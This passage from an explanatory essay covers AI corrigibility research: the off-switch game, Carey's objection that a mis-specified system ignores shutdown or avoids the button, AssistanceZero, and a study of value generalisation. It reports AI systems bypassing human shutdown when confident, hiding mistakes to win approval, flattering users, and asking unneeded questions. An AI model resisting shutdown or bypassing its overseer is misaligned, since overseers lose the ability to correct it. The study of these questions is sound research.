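| The program's choice | Finished (0.6) | Unfinished (0.4) | Expected value |
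|---|---|---|---|
| Send the novel without asking | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell Ben and let him decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring to Ben is best because he stops the program only when sending the novel would be a mistake. His decision gives the program information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the program assigns some probability to the action turning out well and some to it turning out badly.

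The result changes if Ben makes mistakes. If he gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This is still better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 43%. But if the program is 90% sure that the novel is finished, sending it without asking is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so the program bypasses Ben if *e* is above about 18%. If the program is certain that the novel is finished, it bypasses him if there is any chance that he will make a mistake.

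Sometimes that is the right decision. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the best choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when people make errors, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want, though the 90% case shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

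### Carey's objection and the replies

These results require the program to have an accurate model of what Ben might want. If a programmer types 20 instead of −20, sending an unfinished novel scores 20 and sending a finished one scores 10. The program still can't tell whether the novel is finished, but this doesn't affect its decision, because sending it scores well in both cases. According to its model, Ben would never want to stop it. If he tries, the program treats this as a mistake and sends the novel anyway.

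Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raised this objection using an example with a similar sign error. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, the system has the error 10% of the time, and the possible loss is so large that the person does badly on average whatever instructions she gives. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system ignores it.

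If the designers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can gain 0.9 on average. But the faulty system may then avoid situations in which she can give that instruction. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct system shut itself down. If shutting down instead brings exactly the reward the system would otherwise expect, the system will avoid the button for even a trivial gain. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small verified module, and not on a correct model of everything a person might value.

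In reply, Smitha Milli and colleagues propose testing the model of the person. The system follows instructions for a trial period, then checks whether its model would have predicted them. If Ben often stopped a program whose model implied he never would, this test would expose the sign error. Carey answers that such tests catch only some errors, and a rare situation may not arise during the trial.

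Other researchers have tried to specify when deference is guaranteed. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game system will shut down appropriately under certain conditions, including that the system knows everything the person observes and that the person never asks it to shut down unnecessarily. These conditions are hard to meet with a real user. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to make a system accept correction in a version of the off-switch game where each side may have only partial information. This approach relies less on a theory of human values, but developers still have to give the system those utilities.

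Training might also produce deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Paul Christiano with the idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make accepting correction a stable habit. Whether this works depends on how the habit generalises to situations unlike those in training. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two further approaches that don't require uncertainty about values: making a system indifferent to shutdown, and making it act as if shutdown will never happen.

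### AssistanceZero

Early assistance games usually had only about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger one in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house from ten types of block in an 11 × 10 × 10 space. Only the person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

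PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, performed badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network predicts the finished house, and another predicts the person's next action. It uses both predictions to compare possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does.

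The researchers first needed a model of how people build. Models that assumed nearly optimal behaviour built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. The best model for training assistants combined planning with imitation of five human builders. The researchers then tested three assistants with this simulated builder:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
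|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the builder will do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

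These results show that a large assistance game can be practical, but they don't show that the method is better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the two. One reason is that it is hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, on its own. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded games with a human helper. The task also leaves out most of what makes values difficult, because each player had an exact plan that never changed, and a computer could count the errors.

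### Predicting how training on one value affects others

A model of values can also be used to evaluate an AI system. For example, Reflection averages its test results within categories such as safety and instruction following, then averages the categories with equal weight to get an overall score. Better instruction following can therefore make up for worse safety in this score, although the company's written principles put safety first. Reflection also tests safety separately, but it uses the overall score to compare versions of the model and aims to raise it.

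Developers also want to know in advance what training a model on a value will do. Training models to be warmer, for instance, has made them more likely to flatter users and make mistakes. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied such side effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), using 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four open models on one value at a time, using two training methods. They then gave each copy thousands of written dilemmas in which two values conflicted, and used another language model to score the copy's choices.

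They measure generalisation as the share of the possible improvement that training achieves. Suppose a model acts honestly in 40% of the relevant dilemmas before training on kindness and in 70% afterwards. The effect of kindness on honesty is then (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. If honesty falls, the measure is negative.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from how similar two values were before training. One method compared the wording of the values' descriptions. Another compared the model's internal activity, using each value's average difference in activity between responses that supported it and responses that opposed it. The best methods based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for descriptions. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the training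 effect depends on which of the two values was trained.

A correlation of 0.45 is high enough to help developers decide which side effects to test for first, but too low for them to skip the tests. The result for descriptions gives people who write principles a reason to be careful, since two values that sound alike may affect a model quite differently.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained 64 copies of one small model, each on six randomly chosen values. They then inserted text that violated these values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values. Copies whose six values had similar internal representations tended to resist the inserted text better (a correlation of 0.43), but a consistent set of bad values might be just as robust. In both experiments, a value is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and the results measure how models behave,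 not what people care about.

The study also used internal similarity to group 266 values that Anthropic's assistant Claude had expressed in real conversations. The resulting four groups matched the training effects better than a set of 16 categories based on theories of human values. Schwartz's circle may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a developer trains a model on one of the circle's values, even if it describes people well.

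### Does alignment need a theory of values?

Some researchers think developers can avoid most of these problems by building systems that follow instructions and accept correction. Developers don't need a complete account of Ben's values to build a program that stops when he tells it to. He can correct its mistakes as they arise, or change his mind. A detailed theory of his values built into the program could be wrong, and Carey's example shows that such an error may also prevent people from fixing it.

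Others reply that this only postpones the question. Instructions leave a lot unsaid, so a program needs some idea of what Ben cares about to interpret them. For example, when Reflection trained Beam on tasks that required follow-up questions, the model began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, and the company had to add penalties for them. To decide when a question is worth the interruption, a model needs some idea of which mistakes would matter to the user. Someone also has to decide whose instructions count and which ones to refuse, as Reflection did when it made safety an invariant.

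Correction also has limits, because Ben can't correct what he doesn't notice, and a program rewarded for approval may learn to hide its mistakes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regularly updating the reward works because the person knows at every stage how much each attribute matters to her.

Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn preferences from behaviour is a middle position. Designers do not have to write down what people value, but they still have to build normative assumptions into the choice model.

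How much theory a system needs probably depends on what it does. A reliable stop button needs very little. Beam shows that a company can build a useful assistant with a different theory of values for each kind of task, if people keep checking the results and adjusting the rewards. This approach is harder to use when a system acts for long periods without supervision. If a publisher's deadline expires while Ben is asleep, his program can't ask him whether to send the novel, so it needs a rule for what to do without an answer. Even a rule never to send anything without permission gives up a chance that Ben might have wanted to take.
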